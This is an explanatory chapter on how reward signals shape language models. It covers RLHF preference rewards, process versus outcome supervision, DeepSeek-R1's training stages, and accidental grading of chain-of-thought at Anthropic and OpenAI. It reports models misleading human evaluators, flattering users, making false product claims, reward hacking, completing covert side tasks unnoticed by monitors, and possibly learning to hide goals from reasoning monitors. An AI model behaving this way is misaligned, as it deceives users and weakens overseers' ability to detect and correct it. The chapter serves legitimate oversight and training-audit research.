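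A test on a single problem is too small to trust. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend using several hundred solutions and suggest that whoever proposes a judge should publish the results. The mistakes should vary in kind and severity, because a judge that overlooks a changed number may still catch a missing argument. Mang and colleagues kept their reward model fixed while the policy improved, and they warn that such a grader may misjudge the new kinds of solution that the policy learns to write. A tester should therefore repeat the swap on rollouts from late in training, since a judge that was reliable on early rollouts may be too lenient on later ones.

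## Sorting out human preference feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters usually choose the better of two responses rather than scoring each one, as a language-model judge might. Trainers then turn many of these choices into a reward. Nobody specifies in advance how much each quality of a response counts towards that reward, so anyone who wants to know has to infer it from what the raters could see, what their instructions were and when they judged the responses.

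### From choices to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model then learned to give each response a number r that fits the choices through this formula:

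P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

Suppose raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward r = correctness + 2 × clarity, where each quality is either 0 or 1. A clear wrong answer scores 2 and an unclear right one scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so raters prefer the wrong answer about 73% of the time.

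Someone who sees only the 73% can't recover the weights. It shows that clarity is worth one point more than correctness, and many pairs of weights have that property:

| Weight on correctness | Weight on clarity | Clear wrong answer beats untidy right one | Clear right answer beats clear wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% | 88% |

The raters in the first row don't care about correctness at all, which becomes clear when they compare two equally clear answers, as in the last column. An average can also hide disagreement, because the same 73% would appear if 73 of 100 raters cared only about clarity and the other 27 only about correctness. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

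The policy then trains on r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Leaving out a term that preserves older skills, Ouyang and colleagues maximise the average of

r − β × log(π ÷ π₀)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of each response by e^(r/β). If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, it ends up choosing the clear wrong one 73% of the time, exactly as often as the raters do. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. These values of β are illustrative, but they show how optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

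### Why both labels fit

InstructGPT's training looks outcome-based because the policy responds to a prompt, gets one score from the reward model, and the episode ends. Jia and colleagues treat learning from preferences as an extension of outcome supervision, and they also count the overall quality of a chain of thought as an outcome. Wu's (2025) survey of reward models, *Sailing by the Stars*, defines an outcome reward model as one that evaluates a whole output as a single unit.

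The same training looks process-based in Karnofsky's sense, because a rater who compares two plans for a product launch never learns how well the product would have sold under either. Karnofsky's label depends on the rater not seeing those results, whereas Jia and colleagues label the training by what the rater scores.

A rater can still try to guess a response's consequences. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Raters can mostly answer these by reading the response, so the change made their judgments depend less on predictions.

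### What raters know and what they are told

In their published instructions, Ouyang and colleagues ask raters to look for responses that are helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness includes writing clearly and not rambling, and truthfulness means giving accurate information that doesn't mislead. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. But raters should prefer a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. A formula with fixed weights can't express that rule, because the weight on accuracy depends on the task and on how much the responses differ.

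However, these instructions were for the final evaluations. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so reading the published instructions as a description of the reward would reverse its priorities. Ouyang and colleagues disclose this difference and explain that putting truth and safety first in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. The instructions also changed during the project, so a single version may not describe all of the data.

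What raters have in front of them matters as much as what they are told to value:

| Condition | What can now change the verdict | What the rater can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rater sees the chain of thought | Mistakes in the reasoning, and also its polish | Whether the answer is right |
| The rater has an answer key | Whether the answer is right | Bad reasoning that reaches it |
| The rater can run the code | How the program behaves on the inputs tried | Every other input |
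| The rater has used the result | Whether it met the rater's needs | Slower harms, and harms to other people |

Like language-model judges, raters may not use everything they can see.

### Asking before or after the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the last condition in the table with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which products have it. In one version of the training, the judge gave its verdict at the end of the conversation, and in the other, after a simulated purchase that revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. A language model played both the customer and the judge in training, so no human preferences entered the reward.

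Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained assistants. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, then decided whether to return it. A separate utility score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Assistant trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the result | Utility | Would return the product |
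|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Verdicts after the result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second. The first had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

Both assistants went through the same kind of optimisation, so optimisation alone can't explain the difference. Timing is a better explanation, but the delay mattered only because the judge learned more in the meantime. A judge who could look up the television's resolution during the conversation might have caught the same lie immediately.

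Here, adding an outcome to the reward made the assistant more honest. This is consistent with the tampering argument, which warns against rewarding a model for consequences it can influence. In this task, the customer's expectations were the easiest thing to influence, and immediate verdicts rewarded the assistant for influencing them. A false claim about resolution could raise a customer's hopes without changing what the simulated purchase revealed.

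### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began reversing it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and others involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

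Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ from the paired choices used to train InstructGPT. Users rate a single reply, usually without seeing an alternative, and they are the people it flatters or contradicts. Paid raters compare two replies to someone else, so they have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

The timing of the feedback may be partly to blame. A user can click thumbs-up on encouragement to quit a job long before finding out whether quitting was wise. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It probably also mattered that someone who sees one agreeable reply can't tell what a more candid one would have offered. Training then optimised a combined reward that gave less weight to the main safeguard. But OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, or a comparison with a model that differed only in the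 thumbs data, so its account supports the claim that user feedback contributed to the sycophancy, but not that thumbs-up training caused it.

The decision to release the model was a separate failure. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but small-scale trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The trials also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a weakness with the reward.

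OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the trials look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it reported that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not explain how the reward had changed. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits take longer to observe than clicks, but the delay would not remove the sycophancy problem if OpenAI trained on return visits, because people may come back for the flattery.

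### The study of misled evaluators

GPT-4o's users liked replies that were bad for them. A related worry is that training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long stories and programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, which they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

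| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model from ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for true correctness in a comparison run, correctness went up and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The effect therefore depended on what the reward measured, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

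The three-minute limit can't have taught the models to mislead, because these evaluators' verdicts weren't used in training. But it may have made people easier to fool, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens and most readers would need far longer to read one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and reported a more basic problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The reward models for the story questions never received the story. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story. The policy was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information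 by design, but their paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer policy and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, and the newer policy, the prompting or smaller fixes account for some of the difference from the original result.

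The rerun covers one of the three set-ups and has no human evaluators. It shows that preference training can improve accuracy when the grader has the evidence, but the 28% of answers still wrong might also have become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that the original study shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on paid raters' choices, which they distinguish from training on user feedback. For the story questions, the main cause was the grader's limited view, which optimisation then exploited.

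The programming result needs a different explanation, because its reward didn't come from a preference model. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This is an outcome-based reward with a very narrow definition of the outcome. It agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and it missed the same faults, those that simple tests don't reveal. After training, some faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. Chandna and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged the dense code. If so, the reward may not have made the programs harder to read.

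## Describing a whole training run that mixes rewards

A single label can misdescribe a training run even when we know exactly what each reward depended on. Developers train a model in stages, and within a stage they mix many *environments*, which are sets of tasks with their own scoring. The reward for one response is also often the sum of scores from several graders.

### The rewards behind DeepSeek-R1

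*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models with a mix of rewards. Training for the first, R1-Zero, was close to outcome-based. DeepSeek used GRPO with two rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran the model's code against test cases. For the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. Neither reward discouraged this, because the format check ignored the text between the markers.

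DeepSeek wanted the second model, R1, to reason more readably, and trained it in four stages:

| Stage | Method | What decided which text training reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | Imitation | DeepSeek collected thousands of long, readable examples of reasoning, some of them edited by people |
| 2. Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
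| 3. Selected samples | Imitation | DeepSeek kept correct answers with tidy reasoning, and added examples of other tasks such as writing |
| 4. All kinds of request | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the language reward |

The language reward in the second stage is

(words of the chain of thought in the target language) ÷ (all words of the chain of thought)

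This reward depends on the reasoning but not on whether the reasoning is right. The line about two days in a day would get full marks because it is in English. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

The language reward can also affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose R1 answers a question four times and is right every time, but two of the answers have 10% of their reasoning in the wrong language. Adding the accuracy and language rewards gives 2, 2, 1.9 and 1.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It would assign the same advantages if the last two answers were wrong and all four were entirely in the right language. On questions the policy nearly always gets right, the choice of language therefore determines most of what training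 reinforces.

The third stage has no reward, but it still favours some outcomes and some kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the stage-two policy, kept the correct ones and threw out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then trained the original base model on the selected text. The final R1 therefore contains none of stage two's parameter updates, and the stage-two rewards influenced it only through that text. A list of the rewards applied to R1's own parameters would leave out stage two.

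In the last stage, DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the summary that R1 writes after its reasoning, to interfere less with the reasoning. The score still affected the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The safety model evaluated both the reasoning and the summary. DeepSeek used these two reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, having found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

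### Why DeepSeek did without a PRM

DeepSeek gave several reasons for not using a process reward model (PRM). In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to decide whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. DeepSeek also expected the policy to hack a learned reward model during a long run, and retraining the reward model would take more computing power and complicate training.

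Only the problems with steps and their labels count specifically against process-based rewards. DeepSeek cited the risk of hacking as its reason for keeping both outcome and process reward models out of R1-Zero's training. It later accepted some of that risk for R1 by using learned reward models for a limited time. R1's reasoning was still rewarded without a PRM, since the language reward and the safety model both evaluated it.

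### Anthropic's two errors

A developer's description of its rewards can be wrong if the training code does something nobody intended. Some developers try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, because a model may learn to hide its intentions from a grader that reads its reasoning. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought.

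Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.6, reports that a technical error let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share of them came late in training.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a second, much larger error. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the chain of thought. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

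A grader can have access to the reasoning without its score depending on it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right totals would give the same score without the reasoning. But in some cases the exposed graders included preference models, which could easily give a lower score to a response whose reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. The misuse reports in the earlier error may be more worrying per episode if their graders checked for harmful content, because reasoning about a harmful request is likely to contain harmful content even when the model is deciding to refuse.

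Anthropic doesn't know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible. In one of its tests, the model did just as well on maths problems when paraphrases replaced its reasoning. This is good evidence that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words, at least in maths, but it can't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

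SHADE-Arena is closer to that concern. It tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for its predecessor. In the system card, Anthropic suggested that this drop might come from early training on reasoning written by previous models, or from the model's habit of sometimes thinking aloud in its replies. Anthropic later disclosed the larger error, which is now another possible explanation.

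The label also doesn't fit Mythos Preview's intended rewards. During development, Anthropic added environments that penalise the model for actions such as giving itself extra privileges or destructively deleting files. These environments give no reward for completing the task, because Anthropic didn't want to encourage more covert versions of the same behaviour. Whether Mythos Preview was trained on outcomes therefore depends on which episodes of the run are being described.

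### How an audit could have caught the errors

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that repeating the error matters more than the damage to any one model, because a company's safety assessments become hard to trust if it can't be sure that training went to plan. It credits Anthropic for reporting the errors openly, and notes that the company's risk report doesn't rely heavily on the chain of thought.

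Their most useful suggestion is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes had the fault, the chance that at least one would turn up is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The reader would also have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood Research's staff suspect this may not have been clear to everyone. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, the chance of seeing it falls to about 1%, and an auditor would need to read about 30,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. A program can search more widely by applying the swap test for judges to many rollouts across the run. Redwood also suggests concentrating some checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

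### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake. Its new system for detecting training on the chain of thought, run on past training runs, showed that language-model graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

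OpenAI tested for an effect in three ways. It first compared the scores of graders that saw the reasoning with those of graders that didn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and found that it stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on the score. Finally, it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in a set of experiments. All but one of these put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and they didn't change the properties that OpenAI measured.

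OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, and had no major objection to the monitorability metric. OpenAI has published code for that metric and some of the evaluations behind it, so outsiders can check part of this work.

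The remaining doubts are mostly about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. Redwood Research points out that two graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts anyway, and that much noise could hide the effect of reasoning that changed 1% of a grader's verdicts. Redwood would rather see the average difference between scores with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

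The review also describes a case that would not show up in any of the published evidence. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, the model's reasoning mentions a misaligned goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. That would be 15 in every million rollouts. (The review gives 150, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The model might learn never to mention such goals, with no change in the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood's reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed such admissions. OpenAI staff thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share why.

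Even then, a person reading the model's reasoning would probably catch it attempting something harmful. But developers would lose an early warning, because they would no longer see the model admit to goals it hadn't yet acted on. OpenAI's experiments covered other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and according to the review, these may change at different speeds from rare admissions.

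OpenAI added several missing details at Redwood's request but kept the amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood acknowledges that a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

### Why a small share settles little

It is tempting to dismiss 1.5% of rollouts as too few to matter, or to treat 8% of episodes as proof of damage. Neither follows from the percentage. Consider how strongly an exposed grader discourages some kind of remark in the reasoning. A rough measure is

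average push per episode = f × p × d

where f is the share of episodes in which the grader sees the reasoning, p is the share of those episodes that contain the remark, and d is the average score the remark costs, in standard deviations of the reward. Two invented cases show how misleading f can be by itself:

| | Wide exposure | Narrow exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the reasoning (f) | 8% | 0.01% |
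| Remark appears in those episodes (p) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Score lost (d) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average push | 0.000008 | 0.00005 |

The narrow exposure covers 1/800 as many episodes as the wide one but pushes about six times as hard. If the wide exposure involved only programs that ignore the reasoning, d would be 0 and there would be no direct push.

Redwood's estimates rest on a similar argument. If a model's reasoning accounts for a tiny fraction of the variation in reward, training should change that reasoning about as much as a proportionally smaller run in which it accounts for all the variation. But a tiny fraction of a frontier run can still be a lot of training. Redwood's reviewer speculates that the GPT-5.4 Thinking run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were exposed and the reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens would carry the wrong signal.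 That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

GRPO can magnify a small change in score, as in the example of the language reward. If a judge gives four responses 8, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, and the last lost a point only for a remark in its reasoning, training discourages that response as strongly as if it had scored 0. If the scores had ranged from 2 to 9 for other reasons, one point would have made little difference. A record of the average change in score should therefore include how much scores usually varied within a group.

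Other rewards in the run may or may not counteract an exposed grader's effect. If the grader penalizes long reasoning, every answer check that rewards the model for thinking a problem through pushes the other way. A grader that penalizes admissions of cheating may face no opposing reward, because admitting to cheating rarely helps a model reach the right answer. A few hundred of these penalties could then affect the model more than their share of the run suggests.

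Timing also makes the effect harder to judge. An error near the end leaves less training to reverse it, which is one reason the small Opus 4.6 error may have mattered more than its size suggests. After an early error, the model might stop making the penalised remark, and someone who sampled only later episodes would then find that the grader had access to the reasoning but its scores never seemed to depend on it.

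The effects can also reach models whose graders never saw their reasoning. Anthropic uses transcripts from older models early in the training of new ones, and says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains on previous models' outputs. Redwood's reviewer thinks this inheritance, or spillover from rewards on the final reply, could plausibly reduce the reliability of reasoning more than the small amount of accidental grading does.

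### A model run description

A useful description gives each reward its own row, which lists the answers to the four questions, the reward's share of training, and when in training it was used. The run below is invented, but its components resemble those of the real runs. Every score in it applies to the whole episode, including the reasoning.

| Reward | What it scores | What the grader sees | Standard | Credit horizon | Share of episodes and timing |
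|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer check | Final answer | Answer and key | Do they match? | Whole episode | 45%, throughout |
| Code tests | Finished program | Test results | Do all tests pass? | Whole episode | 30%, throughout |
| Language consistency, added to the two rewards above | Chain of thought | Chain of thought | What share is in the user's language? | Whole episode | The same 75%, throughout |
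| Preference model | Reply | Question and reply | Which reply would raters prefer? | Whole episode | 20%, last quarter |
| Permission check | Actions | Log of actions | Did the model exceed its permissions? | Whole episode | 3%, last quarter |
| Office-task judge | Finished document | Document and, by mistake, chain of thought | Does the document meet the rubric? Effect of the reasoning unknown | Whole episode | 2%, last tenth |

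The shares add up to more than 100% because two rewards apply to the same maths and coding episodes. They would also change if the developer counted tokens instead of episodes. If each office task took five times as many tokens as the average other episode, the 2% of episodes that the judge scores would contain about 9% of the tokens. The description should name the unit and give the total, since 2% of a short run is much less training than 2% of a very long one.

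The developer needs to run a swap test to fill in the last row's standard properly. If the judge gives the same scores when the reasoning is altered, the developer can record the exposure as harmless so far as the test could detect. If the scores change, the developer should record in the row how often, by how much, and for what kind of reasoning.

Below the table, the developer should list any stages that used imitation. For R1, this list would include the rule that kept only correct answers with tidy reasoning, and for Mythos Preview, the transcripts from earlier models. The developer should also state who or what selected the examples, whether the reasoning affected the selection, and which model wrote them, so that readers can also look up the rewards that shaped that model.

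## Judging published comparisons of the two kinds of training

To compare process-based with outcome-based training, researchers train several versions of a model, called *arms*, and attribute any difference between them to the reward. This inference is sound only if the arms are otherwise alike. But each arm is a whole training run, and arms with different labels often also differ in their starting model, how the researchers pick the answers they evaluate, or the credit horizon. Given these differences, the best-known comparisons support narrower conclusions than people often draw from them.

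### Trace errors and the starting point

Uesato and colleagues had raters check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model for trace errors. They reported that training directly on final answers left a trace error rate of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. The gap is not necessarily the effect of the reward.

But the two models also began from different places. The first started as a pretrained language model with five worked examples in its prompt. The second started from the same language model after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, so it had already learned to imitate human reasoning before it received any reward. Uesato and colleagues ran final-answer training from both starts, which helps to separate the start from the reward:

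| Reward in reinforcement learning | Trace errors, prompted start | Trace errors, start from human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Final-answer check | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| PRM | Not run | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

In every row, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a reward model helped to pick one. The reward model was the PRM in the last row and an ORM in the others. The main figure is an average over raters. The low end of each range counts only cases where both raters objected, and the high end counts cases where at least one did.

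Changing only the starting point, to human solutions, lowers the trace error rate from 12.4% to 3.7%, which closes the whole gap. Changing only the reward, from the answer check to the ORM, lowers it to 5.5%, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. The two effects overlap, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap. Among models that started from human solutions, the choice of reward made no measurable difference, with error rates of 3.4%, 3.7% and 3.8%.

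The 3.7% result contradicts the claim that 12.4% was the best result for training on final answers. That claim holds only for training that started from a prompted model. Uesato and colleagues count imitating human solutions as process-based, so their broader conclusion that low trace error requires process-based feedback, or a reward model that emulates it, still holds. But the process-based training that mattered may have been this imitation, which took place before reinforcement learning began.

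Disagreement between the raters further weakens the case for the reward. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object, the order reverses, with trace error rates of 2.1% for final-answer training from the prompted start and 2.6% for ORM training. The ORM's apparent benefit comes entirely from solutions the raters disagreed about, which made up about 21% of solutions after final-answer training and 6% after ORM training. Those could be subtle mistakes that one rater missed, or clumsy wording that one rater disliked. The effect of the starting point has the same direction under either rule, but when both raters must object, it rests on about four faulty solutions compared with one.

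"Start" also covers more than the initial model. Training ran in rounds, each of which taught the policy to imitate a new batch of selected solutions. The arms based on human solutions started every round from the fine-tuned model, so the human data kept its influence throughout. The others started every round from the pretrained model. These resets left final-answer training little room to move a policy away from human-style reasoning, and a longer run without them might have gone differently. The arms also differed in smaller ways. In final-answer training, for example, the arm based on human solutions learned from one correct solution per problem in each round, while the prompted arm learned from all of them.

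The way the researchers picked answers mattered about as much as the policy's starting point. With a majority vote, the final-answer policy that started from human solutions had a trace error rate of 12.1%. Using the ORM to choose among the same policy's solutions cut this to 3.7%. The lower figure therefore describes the policy combined with the ORM, and does not apply to a single sampled solution. The cleanest test of outcome training compares the fine-tuned model before and after that training, using a majority vote both times. Wrong final answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while trace errors rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change that Uesato and colleagues say is not statistically significant.

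The PRM row doesn't isolate the effect of step labels versus outcome labels either, because the PRM began as a copy of the ORM and the training run that used it also had a shorter credit horizon. Nobody ran PRM training starting from the prompted model, where a difference would have been easiest to see.

These models date from 2022 and the problems are easy by current standards, so the error rates are out of date. The experiment still shows that a model trained only on final answers can be nearly as accurate as one trained on human solutions while reasoning worse. With a majority vote, the model trained on final answers was wrong 23.5% of the time and the other 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%, respectively. The experiment doesn't show that the reward caused the worse reasoning. Mang and colleagues' later comparison is better evidence for that, because its two runs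 differed only in the reward, and the run that rewarded only answers produced more Miracle Steps.

### Labelling each step or the whole solution

A comparison can avoid the problem of different starts by not training a policy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had one fixed model write solutions and compared reward models by how well they chose among them. In their best-known result, which used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, a PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. Its choice had the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems, a much higher share than an ORM achieved.

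The PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, though. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, in which people had labelled mostly convincing solutions with wrong final answers. The ORM was trained on a set of random samples about ten times as large. The PRM's 78.2% shows what a strong PRM could do at the time, but the gap between the two models could come from the choice of solutions as well as from the labels.

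To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM stood in for human labellers. A small model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and three series of small reward models learned from exactly the same solutions with different labels. One series learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake. Another learned from a single label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step. The last also learned from one label per solution, but a program assigned it by checking the final answer. The face-mask problem shows how the labels differ, assuming that the large PRM judges each step correctly:

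| Solution | Step labels | Whole-solution label from the large PRM | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ends in 12 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonsensical second step, ends in 12 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong second step, ends in 8 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step labels and the large PRM's whole-solution labels apply the same standard, so comparing them isolates the value of knowing where the first mistake is. Comparing the PRM's whole-solution labels with those from the answer check isolates the effect of the standard, since both methods give one label per solution. In each test, a small reward model trained on one kind of label chose among 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels chose best at every amount of training data, and those trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels chose noticeably better than those trained on the answer check.

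Lightman and colleagues are unsure which whole-solution label is the right baseline for outcome supervision. Checking the final answer is more plainly outcome-based, but it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and they think these are unusually common in MATH. They consider the large PRM's whole-solution label more relevant because it represents domains where such solutions are rarer, but they invite readers to decide for themselves.

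The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The large PRM's whole-solution label is the baseline for testing whether a grader should locate mistakes. That label is 0 for the nonsensical solution because of its reasoning, so calling it "outcome supervision" obscures the fact that it is a process standard applied once per solution. The answer check is the baseline for measuring what developers lose by checking only answers, since many of them do exactly that.

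The advantage of step labels is compatible with the theorem from Jia and colleagues that totals are nearly as informative as step rewards. The theorem allows training on totals to need more data, by a factor that grows with the number of steps, and it concerns totals that add up the step rewards. A label that is 1 only if every step is right contains less information than a sum, since it is 0 whether a solution has one mistake or ten. Lightman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the advantage. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model learns little from another "incorrect" label that doesn't locate it.

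All of these scores count correct final answers. The answer check came last even on this measure, which makes the result more convincing as evidence about choosing answers. The result isn't evidence about how a policy behaves when it trains on these rewards. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", arguing that it rewards reasoning people endorse, but no experiment in the paper tests this claim.

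The GPT-4 experiment has the closest result to reward hacking. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as the pool of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scored highly. The PRM's choices stayed reliable. Training a policy selects for high-scoring solutions much more strongly than this, so the result is a reason to worry about ORMs. But the ORM and PRM in this experiment had different training sets, so we can't conclude that outcome labels caused the weakness.

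The step labels also contained outcome information. The people who labelled PRM800K knew the correct final answer, though they had no reference solution. Only about 14% of the solutions they saw reached that answer, so they could usually tell that a solution contained a mistake. The large PRM learned from their labels and then supplied two of the three kinds of label in the controlled comparison.

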